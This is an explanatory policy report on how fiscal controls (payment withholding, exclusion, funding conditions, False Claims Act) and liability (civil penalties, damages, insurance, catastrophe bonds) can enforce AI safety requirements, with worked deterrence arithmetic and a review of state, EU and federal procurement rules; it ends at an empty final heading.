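# Fiscal Controls and Liability as Ways to Enforce AI Safety Requirements

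## The enforcement mechanisms and the laws that use them

An AI safety requirement is a legal or contractual duty intended to prevent harm from an AI system. It applies to the firm that builds the system (the developer) or the organization that uses it (the deployer), and one company can be both. Examples include a duty to test a model before release, a duty to report serious failures within a few days, and a ban on using the system for a particular job.

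Meeting such a duty costs money, because testing takes staff and computing time and delays the product. The firm bears the whole cost, while the people harmed by an untested system are usually strangers to it. Some developers test anyway. In New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, a law on the most powerful models, legislators noted that the major developers had already published safety frameworks voluntarily, but that not all of them gave information that was "consistent and sufficient". California's legislators had made nearly the same finding a few months earlier. An enforcement mechanism is anything that makes a firm worse off for breaching its duty.

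A government can impose that cost through fiscal controls, which use money it pays out, or through liability, which uses money the firm may have to pay because of a harm, a violation or a false statement.

### A worked example

Suppose a vendor supplies a federal agency with an AI system that screens applications for a public benefit from 40,000 people. The vendor bills $12 million a year in twelve invoices of $1 million each. The contract requires it to run tests before each model update and to report serious failures within 72 hours. Skipping the tests would save the vendor $600,000 a year.

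That saving is 5 percent of what the agency pays, or $15 per applicant. If an untested update starts rejecting people who qualify, they bear the loss, while the vendor bills the agency as before. The agency may take months to notice, because on paper a wrongly refused applicant looks much like a rightly refused one. So a vendor that considers only its own finances will skip the tests unless something else changes the financial outcome. Some sanctions grow with the number of invoices and others with the number of applicants.

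### The mechanisms

Withholding payment is the simplest enforcement mechanism. The official who manages the contract refuses to pay all or part of an invoice until the contractor meets the requirement, and doesn't need a court's approval first. Withholding one invoice would keep $1 million from the vendor, more than it would save by skipping tests for a year, but the vendor gets the money once it complies.

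Exclusion bars a firm or its product from government contracts. Officials can debar the firm, which shuts it out of new contracts for a period, or issue a supply chain order against a product or supplier they consider a security risk. The vendor would lose potential future government revenue but keep the money it had already earned.

A funding condition is a duty that a recipient accepts in return for a grant or other public money. It can apply to bodies that sell nothing to the government, such as a university or a state benefits office. If the federal government paid a state to run the benefit program, the condition would bind the state, and the state would have to write the testing duty into its own contract with the vendor.

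Under the federal False Claims Act, anyone who knowingly bills the government falsely owes three times the loss plus a penalty per claim. A bill for a working system can still be false if the vendor hid a broken promise that was material, meaning that it mattered to the government's decision to pay. In a whistleblower (*qui tam*) suit, a private person, often an employee who saw what happened, can bring the case for the government and keep a share of the recovery.

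A private right of action lets private persons, not only officials, sue over a violation. Statutory damages are a sum per violation or per person that the law fixes in advance, so the person suing need not prove how much money the violation cost. Legislators often enact the two together because people whose losses are small or hard to prove would otherwise have little reason to sue. For example, California's companion chatbot law gives an injured person the greater of actual damages or $1,000 per violation, according to Orrick's *U.S. AI Law Tracker*.

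A civil penalty is money that a firm pays to the state in a case brought by a public official, usually the attorney general, who is the state's chief lawyer. A firm can face a penalty even if nobody was harmed. Legislators have preferred civil penalties for laws on the most powerful AI models.

| Mechanism | Who triggers it | Before or after harm | Who receives the money | Whom it cannot reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
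| Withholding payment | The agency's contracting official | Before, if the agency checks in time | The government holds it until the firm complies | Firms with no government contract |
| Exclusion | Agency officials | Usually after misconduct or a warning sign, but before further harm | Nobody; the sales go to competitors | Firms that do not sell to the government and, in practice, suppliers it cannot replace |
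| Funding condition | The agency that awards the money | Before, as a term of the award; the agency may reclaim money later | The government keeps or recovers the grant | Anyone who takes no public money |
| False Claims Act | The Justice Department or a whistleblower | After a false bill, injury or no injury | The US Treasury, less the whistleblower's share | Firms that bill no federal money; honest mistakes |
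| Private right of action | The injured person | After injury, in most laws | The person who sues | Judgment-proof firms; harms that victims cannot trace |
| Statutory damages | Whoever has the right to sue | After a violation, without proof of the amount lost | The person who sues | Judgment-proof firms |
| Civil penalty | An attorney general or regulator | After a violation, injury or no injury | The state | Firms outside the law's thresholds; violations that officials never discover |

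A firm is judgment-proof if it has too few assets to pay the damages a court would award. A small developer with one product and little cash may be judgment-proof from the start, and in that case the threat of larger damages makes no difference to it.

The mechanisms listed as "Before harm" in the table work that early only if someone checks compliance. The vendor breaches its contract the day it ships an untested update, but the agency can withhold payment for that breach only if it asks for the test results. A developer that sells only to consumers has no contracting official and no federal invoices to falsify, so the remaining enforcement mechanisms are civil penalties and private suits.

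### Civil penalties for frontier developers

California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 1, 2026, is the oldest of the state laws on "frontier" models, which it defines as general-purpose models whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations. Its penalties fall on large frontier developers, meaning those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), such a developer owes up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, if it:

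- fails to publish or submit a document that the act requires;
- makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or about its own compliance;
- fails to report a critical safety incident, normally within 15 days of discovery;
- breaks the safety framework that it wrote for itself.

Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty. Frontier developers below the revenue line must also report incidents, but the penalty section covers only large developers, so smaller ones face no fine under it for failing to report. For a large developer, $1 million is less than 0.2 percent of a year's revenue. The act has no rule for counting violations, so it is unclear how high the total penalty could be. Employees can sue over retaliation, and the law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that those punished for reporting a danger can seek a court order and attorney's fees. This protects people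 the attorney general will probably depend on for information.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. New York State Senate's *Section 1427* (2026) caps penalties at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, again in a suit by the attorney general, and rules out any private right of action under the act. Developers have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. The governor signed the final version on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the amendment reduced the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million for first violations and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones.

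New York also has a smaller sanction that doesn't require a lawsuit. Large developers must file a disclosure statement with a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Under *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* (Public.Law, 2026), that office can, after notice and a hearing, impose a penalty of $1,000 for each day the statement is missing or remains false. Over a full year, the penalty would total $365,000.

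Illinois became the third state with a frontier AI law on July 6, 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) reports that the law takes effect on January 1, 2027, and identifies its main novelty as a yearly audit by an independent third party. The audits begin in 2028. As in California and New York, only the attorney general can enforce the law, but the audits give the Illinois attorney general a regular outside check on whether developers followed their own frameworks, which the other two states' laws do not provide.

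### Colorado, Texas and the European Union

On May 14, 2026, Colorado's governor signed the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, which replaces the state's 2024 AI Act, for some time the broadest state law on AI. The new law applies to decisions from January 1, 2027. The AI company xAI had filed a lawsuit against the old act on April 9, and National Law Review attributes the new law's narrower approach at least partly to that suit. The new law covers automated systems that materially influence decisions about jobs, housing, credit, health care and similar matters, including eligibility for public benefits. Developers must give deployers documentation on intended uses and known limitations. Deployers must tell people when such a system is in use, explain an adverse outcome within 30 days and offer human review where that is commercially reasonable.

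The penalty is up to $20,000 per violation, and Colorado's Consumer Protection Act, through which the attorney general enforces the new law, counts a separate violation for each consumer or transaction. A deployer that failed to explain its decision to 1,000 rejected applicants could therefore face up to $20 million in penalties. Until 2030, however, the attorney general must first give violators 60 days to fix any violation that can be fixed, unless the breach was knowing or repeated. The new law creates no new private right of action, but it leaves existing discrimination law intact and provides for courts to divide fault between developer and deployer. The legislature set aside $46,190 for the first year of the attorney general's work, assuming it would take 0.4 of one full-time employee, which seems too little for many investigations. The Colorado Attorney General's Office filed draft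 rules on August 11, 2026, and from January 2028 it must report each year how many actions it has brought and how many cure periods it has offered.

The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act has been in force since January 1, 2026. Future of Privacy Forum's *Enacted AI Legislation* summarizes the act as restricting AI systems built or used for certain purposes, including unlawful discrimination, violations of constitutional rights and the encouragement of crime or physical harm. The statutory text, House Bill 149, requires intent, so a developer whose system discriminates through carelessness is not liable under it. Only the attorney general can sue, and only after the firm has had 60 days to cure the violation. Penalties run from $10,000 to $12,000 for a curable violation, from $80,000 to $200,000 for an incurable one, and from $2,000 to $40,000 a day for a continuing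 one.

The European Union's AI Act ties its fines to the size of the firm. Article 99 allows fines of up to €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide yearly turnover for a prohibited practice such as social scoring, €15 million or 3 percent for breaking most other duties, and €7.5 million or 1 percent for giving authorities false information. The ceiling is the higher of the two figures, or the lower for small firms. National authorities impose these fines and have had the power to do so for prohibited practices since August 2, 2025. The European Commission can fine providers of general-purpose models up to €15 million or 3 percent, under powers that began on August 2, 2026. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the duties for "high-risk" systems to December 2, 2027 for most uses and August 2, 2028 for AI inside regulated products. For a developer with $10 billion in turnover, 3 percent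 is $300 million, compared with California's $1 million per violation.

American state AI laws also face a fiscal control. In December 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to withhold funding from states that regulate AI, and ordered a task force to challenge state laws it deemed "onerous", as Alston & Bird's *State of the (Artificial) Union* (2026) describes. The order makes exceptions, including for how governments buy AI, so a state that puts safety requirements into its own purchasing contracts runs less risk than one that regulates the whole market. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) found that, despite the order, states were regulating AI more six months later.

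None of these laws would make the benefits vendor pay for skipping its tests. The California, New York and Illinois laws do not cover it because it is not a large frontier developer. Colorado's act covers public benefits, but it requires developers only to provide documentation and notice of updates, not to test. In Texas the vendor would be liable only if it intended the harm. The EU classes the screening of benefit applicants as high-risk and will require testing, but only for systems on the European market or with output used there. The vendor's duty to test therefore rests on its contract with the agency. The General Services Administration, which buys on behalf of federal agencies, drafted a standard AI clause for such contracts in 2026.

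## Working out whom a sanction reaches and how large it must be

If the benefits vendor considers only money, it will run its tests when they cost less than the expected sanction. The expected sanction is the size of the sanction multiplied by the chance that the vendor will have to bear it, which gives the average loss per violation over many such violations. The break-even probability is the cost of complying divided by the size of the sanction. When the chance of a sanction is higher than that, complying is cheaper.

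Suppose the most the agency would ever do is keep 5 percent of a year's invoices, or $600,000, exactly what the vendor saves by skipping the tests. The break-even probability is then 100 percent, so the vendor would have to be certain of losing the money, and even then it would only come out even. If the agency could keep the whole $12 million, a 5 percent chance would be enough. A court judgment of $40 million, or $1,000 for each of the 40,000 applicants, would need only a 1.5 percent chance. But if the vendor has just $3 million in assets it can't lose more than that, and the break-even probability rises to 20 percent. (These figures treat withheld money as gone for good, not as paid out once the vendor complies.)

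The chance of a sanction is the product of several chances. If the agency notices skipped tests one time in four and acts on half of what it notices, the chance is 12.5 percent and the sanction must exceed $4.8 million. The vendor owns less than that, so no judgment would be enough to deter it. If the agency instead requires test results with every invoice, it always notices skipped tests. Even if it still acts only half the time, a sanction of just over $1.2 million will do, about a quarter of the earlier amount.

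### Certainty and severity

The economist Gary Becker worked out this reasoning for lawbreaking in general in *Crime and Punishment* (Becker 1974), an essay first published in 1968. He assumed that people commit an offense when they expect to gain more from it than from any other use of their time and resources. The assumption covered tax evasion and traffic violations as well as robbery, so it also fits a vendor deciding whether to skip a test.

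An offender who is indifferent to risk cares only about the expected sanction, so doubling the fine and halving the chance of conviction makes no difference to the offender but saves the government money on police and courts. Fines also cost society little, because somebody else receives what the offender loses, whereas prisons need guards and buildings. Taken to its extreme, this reasoning favors catching very few offenders and fining them enormously.

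Becker saw reasons not to rely entirely on rare, severe punishment. Judges widely believed that certainty of punishment deterred more than severity, and early estimates for seven serious crimes in the United States mostly supported this. Becker took this to mean that offenders like risk. He also noted that judges and juries may refuse to convict when the punishment is very harsh. The crime estimates are a weak guide to companies, but a company with few assets has a separate reason to fear a certain penalty more than a severe one. A 1.5 percent chance of a $40 million judgment has the same expected cost as a certain loss of $600,000. But a vendor with $3 million can lose no more than that, so its expected loss from the 1.5 percent chance is only $45,000.

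Punitive damages are money that a court awards on top of compensation for the victim's loss. In *Punitive Damages*, Polinsky and Shavell (1998) argued that, for deterrence, courts should ordinarily award them only if the injurer had a significant chance of escaping liability, and that total damages should equal the harm divided by the probability of being held liable. This has become the standard economic answer to how far damages should rise when violators often escape. Suppose a vendor's untested update wrongly refuses 1,000 people who lose $2,000 each, and such a case succeeds one time in four. The total harm is $2 million, so the award should be $8 million, of which $6 million is punitive. On average, the vendor then pays for exactly the harm it does.

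The break-even figure for the same case is $2.4 million ($600,000 divided by one quarter). If the contract already specifies which tests to run, any sanction above $2.4 million is enough to get them run, and raising it to $8 million adds little except a greater risk of bankrupting the vendor. If the law only requires the vendor to be careful, the $8 million award is better because it makes the vendor weigh each precaution against the harm it would prevent.

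Both formulas need an estimate of the probability of being caught, and courts produce little evidence for one. Ball (2025) points out in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that the vast majority of tort cases (private suits over injuries) end in dismissal or settlement, so a court seldom establishes what happened. A legislator who picks a multiplier of three or four is mostly guessing. The False Claims Act's tripling of losses, for example, fully offsets a one-in-three chance of being caught but not a lower one.

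### Firms that cannot pay

A vendor with $3 million in assets is judgment-proof against a $40 million award because it cannot pay the full amount. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) shows that someone with $30,000 will treat a $100,000 liability as if it were $30,000. That person will take too little care, and will also take up dangerous activities that would not be worthwhile if they had to pay for all the harm. Shavell's example is an electric utility that builds a nuclear plant because the most it can lose is its own $100 million in assets, even though an accident could cost billions.

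How much a firm must own before liability induces proper care depends partly on the liability rule. Under strict liability a firm pays for any harm it causes, however careful it was, while under negligence it pays only if it took less care than the law requires. Suppose that in any year an untested update has a 4 percent chance of doing $40 million of harm, that testing cuts the chance to 1 percent, and that victims always win their suits. Testing costs $600,000 and prevents $1.2 million of expected harm, so the vendor ought to do it. Under strict liability, testing lowers the expected payments of a vendor with $3 million by only $90,000, and a vendor would need more than $20 million in assets for testing to save it money. Under negligence, a vendor that tests owes nothing, so the threshold falls to $15 million, which is still far more than this vendor has. Shavell proved the general result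 that negligence induces proper care at lower asset levels than strict liability does.

A small effect works in the other direction. A court could otherwise have taken the money a poor firm spends on tests, so the tests cost the firm less than their price. Trout (2025), an employee of an AI insurance firm, credits this point to the economist T. Randolph Beard in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* and agrees with Shavell that the effect matters less as accidents become rarer. In the example, it lowers the strict-liability threshold from $20 million to $19.8 million.

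Trout cites studies of long-term environmental hazards and of drilling as strong evidence that firms with few assets take less care, and reports that compulsory insurance can improve the outcome. AI firms' record of large judgments is too short for a similar study.

Compulsory insurance works by making the premium depend on whether the vendor runs the tests. A fair premium for the vendor's $40 million risk would be $1.6 million a year without tests and $400,000 with them. The $1.2 million difference is twice what the tests cost, so even the vendor with $3 million would run them. It wouldn't buy this insurance voluntarily, though, because 92.5 percent of the premium would cover losses it could never be made to pay. If the insurer can't tell whether the vendor ran the tests, the premium is the same either way, and in Shavell's model the vendor then takes no care at all, which is worse than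 having no insurance. So a law that requires coverage should also give the insurer access to the test results.

Shavell considered several alternatives. Holding a parent company or other controlling party liable helps if that party has money and can influence the firm. Criminal penalties can deter people who have no assets to lose, but they are costly to use. A minimum asset requirement is simple but crude. A $40 million minimum, for example, would shut out a vendor that tests properly and could easily afford the $400,000 of harm it can be expected to cause each year. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, repeats the warning that such requirements can exclude firms that ought to take part. Direct safety regulation acts before any harm occurs, whatever the firm owns, but it depends on the regulator knowing what to require.

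Shavell's *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) lists four considerations for choosing between liability and rules set in advance: whether private parties or officials know more about the risk, whether the parties could pay for the harm, whether victims would actually sue, and the administrative costs. In the benefits case, the vendor knows its system better than the agency does, which favors liability. But the vendor can't pay for the harm, and a wrongly refused applicant will rarely discover that an untested update was the cause. Both facts strongly favor rules. A companion paper, Shavell's *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1984), found that using the two together is generally better than using either alone, because regulators know too little to set ideal rules and liability is weaker when parties can't pay or victims don't sue.

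### Three firms compared

OpenAI, a frontier developer, had annualized revenue (one month's revenue multiplied by twelve) of about $50 billion at the end of November 2026, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Fortune summarized in December. In mid-2025 the Defense Department gave OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. If OpenAI had received the full $200 million in a single year, it would have equaled 0.4 percent of its annualized revenue in November 2026.

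Civilian agencies have paid much less. In August 2025 the General Services Administration, through a purchasing program called OneGov, let agencies buy OpenAI's ChatGPT Enterprise for $1 per agency for a year. Anthropic matched the price for Claude, and Google offered Gemini for 47 cents. In September 2025 xAI, now part of SpaceX, agreed to 42 cents per agency until March 2027, so an official could withhold at most 42 cents per agency under that agreement. The developers presumably accepted these prices in the hope of later sales, so they might respond to the threat of losing future contracts. OpenAI's $1 price covered only the year to August 2026, and if agencies paid a commercial price after that, officials could withhold a larger sum.

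Compliance also costs such a firm more. Suppose a testing requirement delays for one month a product that brings in 1 percent of OpenAI's revenue. The lost sales come to about $42 million. California's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is less than that even if the firm is certain to pay it, unless the attorney general can count 42 violations. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, contrast this cap with Senate Bill 1047, an earlier, vetoed California bill that dealt with liability for harm. The European Union's ceiling of 3 percent of turnover would be $1.5 billion on turnover of $50 billion, so the expected fine would equal the lost sales if the probability of a fine were about 3 percent.

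The benefits vendor, by contrast, depends on public contracts. Permanently withholding one month's invoice would deter it if the chance of that penalty were 60 percent, and withholding the full year's invoices would deter it at a 5 percent chance. Lawsuits can reach only its $3 million in assets. For a firm like this, withholding payments works better than suing, provided that the agency is willing to do it. The agency may hesitate, because the vendor could go bankrupt and stop screening applications.

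The third firm is a start-up that sells AI legal advice to the public and has $500,000 in the bank. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) describes companies of this sort, which can serve thousands of users at low cost, so one systematic error can cause many times more damage than they could pay for. Their contracts frequently limit their liability, and their customers, who often chose AI because they couldn't afford a lawyer, can seldom afford to sue. If proper testing costs $600,000, no later sanction can make it worthwhile, because the start-up has only $500,000 to lose. Only a requirement that applies before the first sale, such as compulsory insurance, would reach this firm, and it might well close the business.

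| | Frontier developer | Benefits vendor | Legal-advice start-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed cost of complying | $42 million | $600,000 | $600,000 |
| Payments the government could withhold in a year | About $1 per agency under OneGov; up to $200 million under a defense contract | $12 million | None |
| Break-even probability if it withholds them all | Over 100 percent for OneGov; 21 percent for the defense contract | 5 percent | No payments to withhold |
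| Largest fine or judgment it could pay | At least $1.5 billion, the EU ceiling | $3 million | $500,000 |
| Break-even probability for that sum | About 3 percent | 20 percent | Over 100 percent |

### Harm larger than any firm's assets

Fines and lawsuits seem to reach frontier developers easily only when the harm is of an ordinary size. Some researchers fear that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, for instance by helping someone make a biological weapon. Law professor Gabriel Weil uses COVID-19 as a yardstick in *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (2026), putting its cost to the United States at an estimated $16 trillion. A firm with $500 billion in assets could pay about 3 percent of that. Weil argues that judgments above a firm's liquidation value add no deterrence.

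Weil's best-known remedy, proposed in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, is to make developers pay for the risk of a catastrophe before one happens. Courts would award punitive damages when an AI system causes a smaller harm that the developer can pay for, if it came from the same kind of failure that could cause the catastrophe. Suppose, for illustration, that a developer's weak containment carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe and a 1 in 100 chance of a minor accident that costs $10 million. The expected harm from the catastrophe is $100 million, nearly all of which the developer can ignore. To make the developer bear that expected harm through an accident that has only a 1 in 100 chance of happening, the court would have to award $10 billion in punitive damages.

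The $10 billion award is a thousand times the compensation, and *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) raises several objections to it. Courts have never used punitive damages this way, and doing so might violate the Constitution's guarantee of due process. Smaller harms that reliably accompany the catastrophic risk may be hard to find, and courts would have to estimate the connection case by case with poor information. In the example, a jury that put the odds of catastrophe at 1 in 100,000 would award only $1 billion, and no trial could show which figure was right. Trout also doubts that such a noisy signal would make developers more careful, since they might find good lawyers a safer investment than safety research.

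Developers might also learn to prevent the small accidents and leave the large risk alone. In the discussion of *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, Weil accepted this possibility and answered that the punitive award should depend heavily on how closely the small harm is correlated with the large one. That is the right principle, but it makes the award depend even more on a number that nobody can measure well.

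Weil's more recent proposal would require developers to carry liability insurance. Insurers would check developers' safety because they lose money when they misjudge a risk, whereas an auditor whom the developer chooses and pays has a reason to be lenient. Weil acknowledges that this works only up to what insurers can pay. Beyond that point the insurer is judgment-proof too, so the chance of an extreme catastrophe barely affects the premium. For losses above that limit, Weil suggests, among other things, making every frontier developer pay a share of the damages from any catastrophe that one of them causes, as American nuclear operators must after a reactor accident. Weil also argues that the precautions against insurable losses, such as security against model theft and close monitoring of AI agents, are largely the ones that reduce catastrophic risk. This seems plausible for a stolen or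 escaped model but is less convincing for dangers that cause no smaller losses first.

Insurance markets can also fail under heavy liability. Ball writes that in the 1980s American tort law made coverage unaffordable or unavailable for vaccine makers, day care providers and many others. Geistfeld (2026) adds in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* that strict liability could leave the people it protects worse off if it raises the cost of insuring against injury by more than the added safety is worth to them.

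Investors might supply some of the money that insurers can't. Reti and Weil (2026), in *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable*, propose catastrophe bonds, which insurers already use for hurricanes and earthquakes. Investors put money into a fund and earn a high yearly return, but lose the money if a defined disaster occurs. Reti and Weil assume that five developers each pay $10 million a year and that these payments equal 10 to 14 percent of the sum invested, which would support a fund of $350 million to $500 million. Each developer's payment would rise or fall with an independent rating of its safety. The market could grow, but at this size the incentive is weak, because a developer's whole yearly payment is less than a quarter of the $42 million that a month's delay costs in the example above.

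Trout's 2024 paper proposes instead that the government cover the losses from a disaster and charge developers above a certain computing threshold a fee for each training run. The fee would depend on risk estimates from a regular survey of experts, scored in a way that rewards honest answers. Because the firm pays for risk before any harm occurs and without going to court, the scheme avoids most of the problems of punitive damages. However, it depends heavily on the survey, and Trout acknowledges that the scoring method needs more testing. Trout also acknowledges that governments, too, are judgment-proof if the disaster threatens human survival.

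Trout's 2025 paper examined how judgment-proof the leading developers are by considering whether they could pay $20 billion, roughly what insurers might be able to cover. On mid-2025 figures, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon clearly could, and many start-ups could not. The answer for OpenAI and Anthropic was uncertain because it depended on whether investors would put in more money after a disaster. OpenAI's revenue has grown several times over since then, but The Next Web reported an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion for the third quarter of 2026, so the company probably still depends on its investors.

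Trout was surprised to conclude that a lack of assets was not the main problem. He doubts that the chief executives of OpenAI and xAI would act much differently if their firms had to hold $20 billion in cash against accidents. The firms are racing for a market that they believe will be enormous, and some of their leaders say the outcome will decide humanity's future. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, argues that liability still addresses the core policy problem most directly, and disagrees with three researchers who would use it only to fill gaps until regulation arrives. But a developer that fears losing the market will count a month's delay as far more than $42 million in lost sales. If it puts the cost at $1.5 billion, even the European Union's maximum fine would deter it only if the fine were certain.

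## Writing an AI requirement into a contract so that it can be checked

Any fiscal control on the benefits vendor depends on the wording of the testing requirement in its contract. As the earlier example showed, a much smaller sanction is enough when the agency can see whether the vendor ran the tests.

A requirement is checkable if someone other than the vendor can tell by a set date whether the vendor met it, using evidence the vendor can't easily fake. A promise to test "adequately" isn't checkable, because the vendor decides what is adequate and nobody else sees the results. Federal buyers began writing standard terms for AI in late 2025, but few of those terms are checkable.

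### What vendors must disclose under M-26-04

*Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), usually called M-26-04, told federal agencies what to require when they buy a large language model (LLM). Russell Vought directs the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which sets purchasing policy across the government. The document carries out Executive Order 14319 of July 2025, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which set out two "Unbiased AI Principles" requiring models to answer factual questions truthfully and to be politically neutral.

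The memo covers every LLM an agency buys, except in national security systems, where OMB only encourages its use. Agencies must put the terms into new solicitations and should add them to an existing contract before extending it. The memo lapses in December 2027 unless OMB renews it. At a minimum, an agency must request:

- the acceptable use policy, which sets out what customers may and may not do with the model;
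- a model, system or data card, which is the developer's summary of training, known risks and test scores;
- tutorials or guides for users;
- a way for users to report outputs that violate the principles.

Major developers already publish most of this, so they can comply easily and the agency learns little. An agency that wants more can request the results and methods of the vendor's bias tests, the standing instructions that steer the model's answers, and any changes the vendor made to satisfy a foreign government. Vought advises against demanding sensitive technical data such as model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Nearly everything the agency receives is therefore the vendor's own account of its product.

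The memo is firmer about payment, saying that agencies should identify the disclosure requirements in the contract as "material to eligibility and payment" so that they can terminate for default if a vendor refuses to correct a violation. The wording may also matter in a fraud case, where materiality is often the hardest point to prove. It covers the disclosures rather than the model's behavior, which makes sense because an official can prove that a document is missing much more easily than that a model is biased.

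The executive order requires contracts to charge the vendor for decommissioning a system if the agency terminates for noncompliance after a "reasonable period to cure", meaning time to fix a breach before the sanction applies. The memo sets no cure period and has no rule on who pays for decommissioning. The order doesn't specify a number of days, so whoever drafts the contract has to choose one.

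### The GSA clause

The General Services Administration (GSA) released its first draft of a standard AI clause, numbered 552.239-7001, in March 2026. The draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), dealt mostly with data. The government would own whatever its employees typed into the system and whatever the system produced. Vendors would not be allowed to train models on this material, and would have to keep it apart from other customers' data and delete it at the end of the contract.

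One provision in the draft was strictly checkable. It let GSA run its own automated tests on the live system at any time and keep the test questions secret. A vendor can't tune its model to questions it has never seen, and it can't easily dispute a bad score.

The draft would also have overridden vendors' own usage limits. It gave the government a license for "any lawful Government purpose" and barred the system from refusing a request because of the vendor's discretionary policies, though the vendor would not have had to retrain the model. Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026) notes that the draft came just after the government's public break with Anthropic, which had refused to let the Defense Department use its models for all lawful purposes. The government argues that a supplier should not decide which lawful work an agency may do. But a usage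 limit is often the only safety requirement that applies to a given use, and a contract that cancels it gives the agency a less restricted system than the one the public buys.

Baker Botts' *GSA's New AI Clause* illustrates a different problem for smaller sellers with the example of a 200-person company that sells a document analysis tool to the Department of Veterans Affairs. The draft would have made the company responsible for its AI supplier's compliance with every provision, although it had accepted that supplier's terms by clicking a button and could not negotiate them.

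GSA published a revised draft on June 17. The Professional Services Council, a trade group for contractors, welcomed the draft's narrower license but still thought its duties were unworkable for developers of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download (PSC, 2026). Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) lists other concessions, including a cap on removal costs and written notice with a chance to fix violations before termination for cause.

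*Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) describes the main objections in the more than 75 comments on the clause. Palantir, which sells a data platform that runs other companies' models, called it "irrational" to hold a platform responsible for models it doesn't control. It asked GSA to withdraw the rule, arguing that the agency had no authority to issue one for the whole government. Nvidia argued that the publisher of an open model could not accept the duties, because it has no contract with the government and may never see government data, so the rule would in effect shut open models out of federal work. Microsoft shared the concern about open and third-party models. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, a contractors' association, said its members could not guarantee a model's neutrality or stop a commercial AI provider's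 staff from reviewing content.

Each objection is reasonable, but if GSA had accepted all of them in full, nobody would have been responsible for the model. GSA instead attached the duties to whoever handles government data, much as Nvidia had suggested. The final text took effect on October 19, 2026, as a "class deviation", a policy that officials can apply while formal rulemaking follows. GSA planned to add it to the Multiple Award Schedule, its main catalog of standing contracts, on November 6. The table compares the March draft with the final text as described in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) and *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an alert from the law firm Wiley.

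| Subject | March 2026 draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts covered | Contracts for AI, including AI the contractor uses to do the work | Purchases in which an LLM is a material feature and handles government data; not a contractor's internal tools |
| Model behavior | "Commercial efforts" to follow the Unbiased AI Principles | "Reasonable efforts" to make the model accurate and objective and to have it admit uncertainty |
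| Suppliers | Contractor answers for every AI provider it uses | Contractor passes the clause down to subcontractors that handle government data, and uses "best efforts" to vet them |
| Notice within 72 hours | Security incidents | Material violations of the clause |
| Notice within 7 days | Changes that increase bias or weaken safety guardrails | Largely the same |
| Suspension | Until the vendor fixes the problem | At any time |
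| Removal costs | Reasonable costs, if the agency terminates over the Unbiased AI Principles | After termination for cause, at most 25 percent of the affected order |

Flow-down means passing a clause on to subcontractors. Under the final text, a contractor can demonstrate its own compliance by showing flow-down terms, records of its vetting, and attestations, which are subcontractors' signed statements that they comply. The chain of responsibility may therefore consist entirely of promises. Contractors need not pass the foreign-control requirements down to the makers of fully open models, whose code, training data and weights are all public, but this exception doesn't cover other open-weight models.

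If the benefits vendor's $12 million order ended for cause, the vendor could owe up to $3 million in removal costs, which is everything it has. But the clause applies only if an LLM is a material feature of the screening system, so it wouldn't cover a system that scores applications with an ordinary statistical model.

Even where it applies, the clause is mainly about data protection, with a duty of accuracy added. According to these accounts, neither M-26-04 nor the GSA clause requires a vendor to test for dangerous capabilities, such as giving useful help with a biological weapon or a cyberattack. The government may assess a model for "safety" but doesn't have to. The seven-day notice of weaker guardrails comes closest to an AI safety requirement, but a vendor that skipped its tests wouldn't know that an update had made the system worse, so it would have nothing to report.

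Another OMB memo, M-25-21 of April 2025, does require testing before use for "high-impact" AI, a category that includes decisions about public benefits. This duty falls on the agency, which can hardly meet it without evidence from the vendor.

Reactions to the final text were mostly relieved. Will (2026), in *‘Hallelujah’*, reported that Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law scholar at George Washington University, said "Hallelujah" to the near disappearance of "unbiased AI principles", which she considered technically and contractually unworkable. The phrase survives only in a requirement that contractors supply, on request, documents and testing methods tied to the principles, although GSA cut the list of principles from the clause. The government also kept its right to test for "unsolicited ideological content", and Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights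 group, told Will that she didn't know exactly what that meant. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thought an official could still use the accuracy duty to pressure a vendor, though with less room than before. A term nobody can define is hard to enforce in court, but officials don't need to go to court because they can suspend the product at any time.

### Unchecked promises in defense cybersecurity

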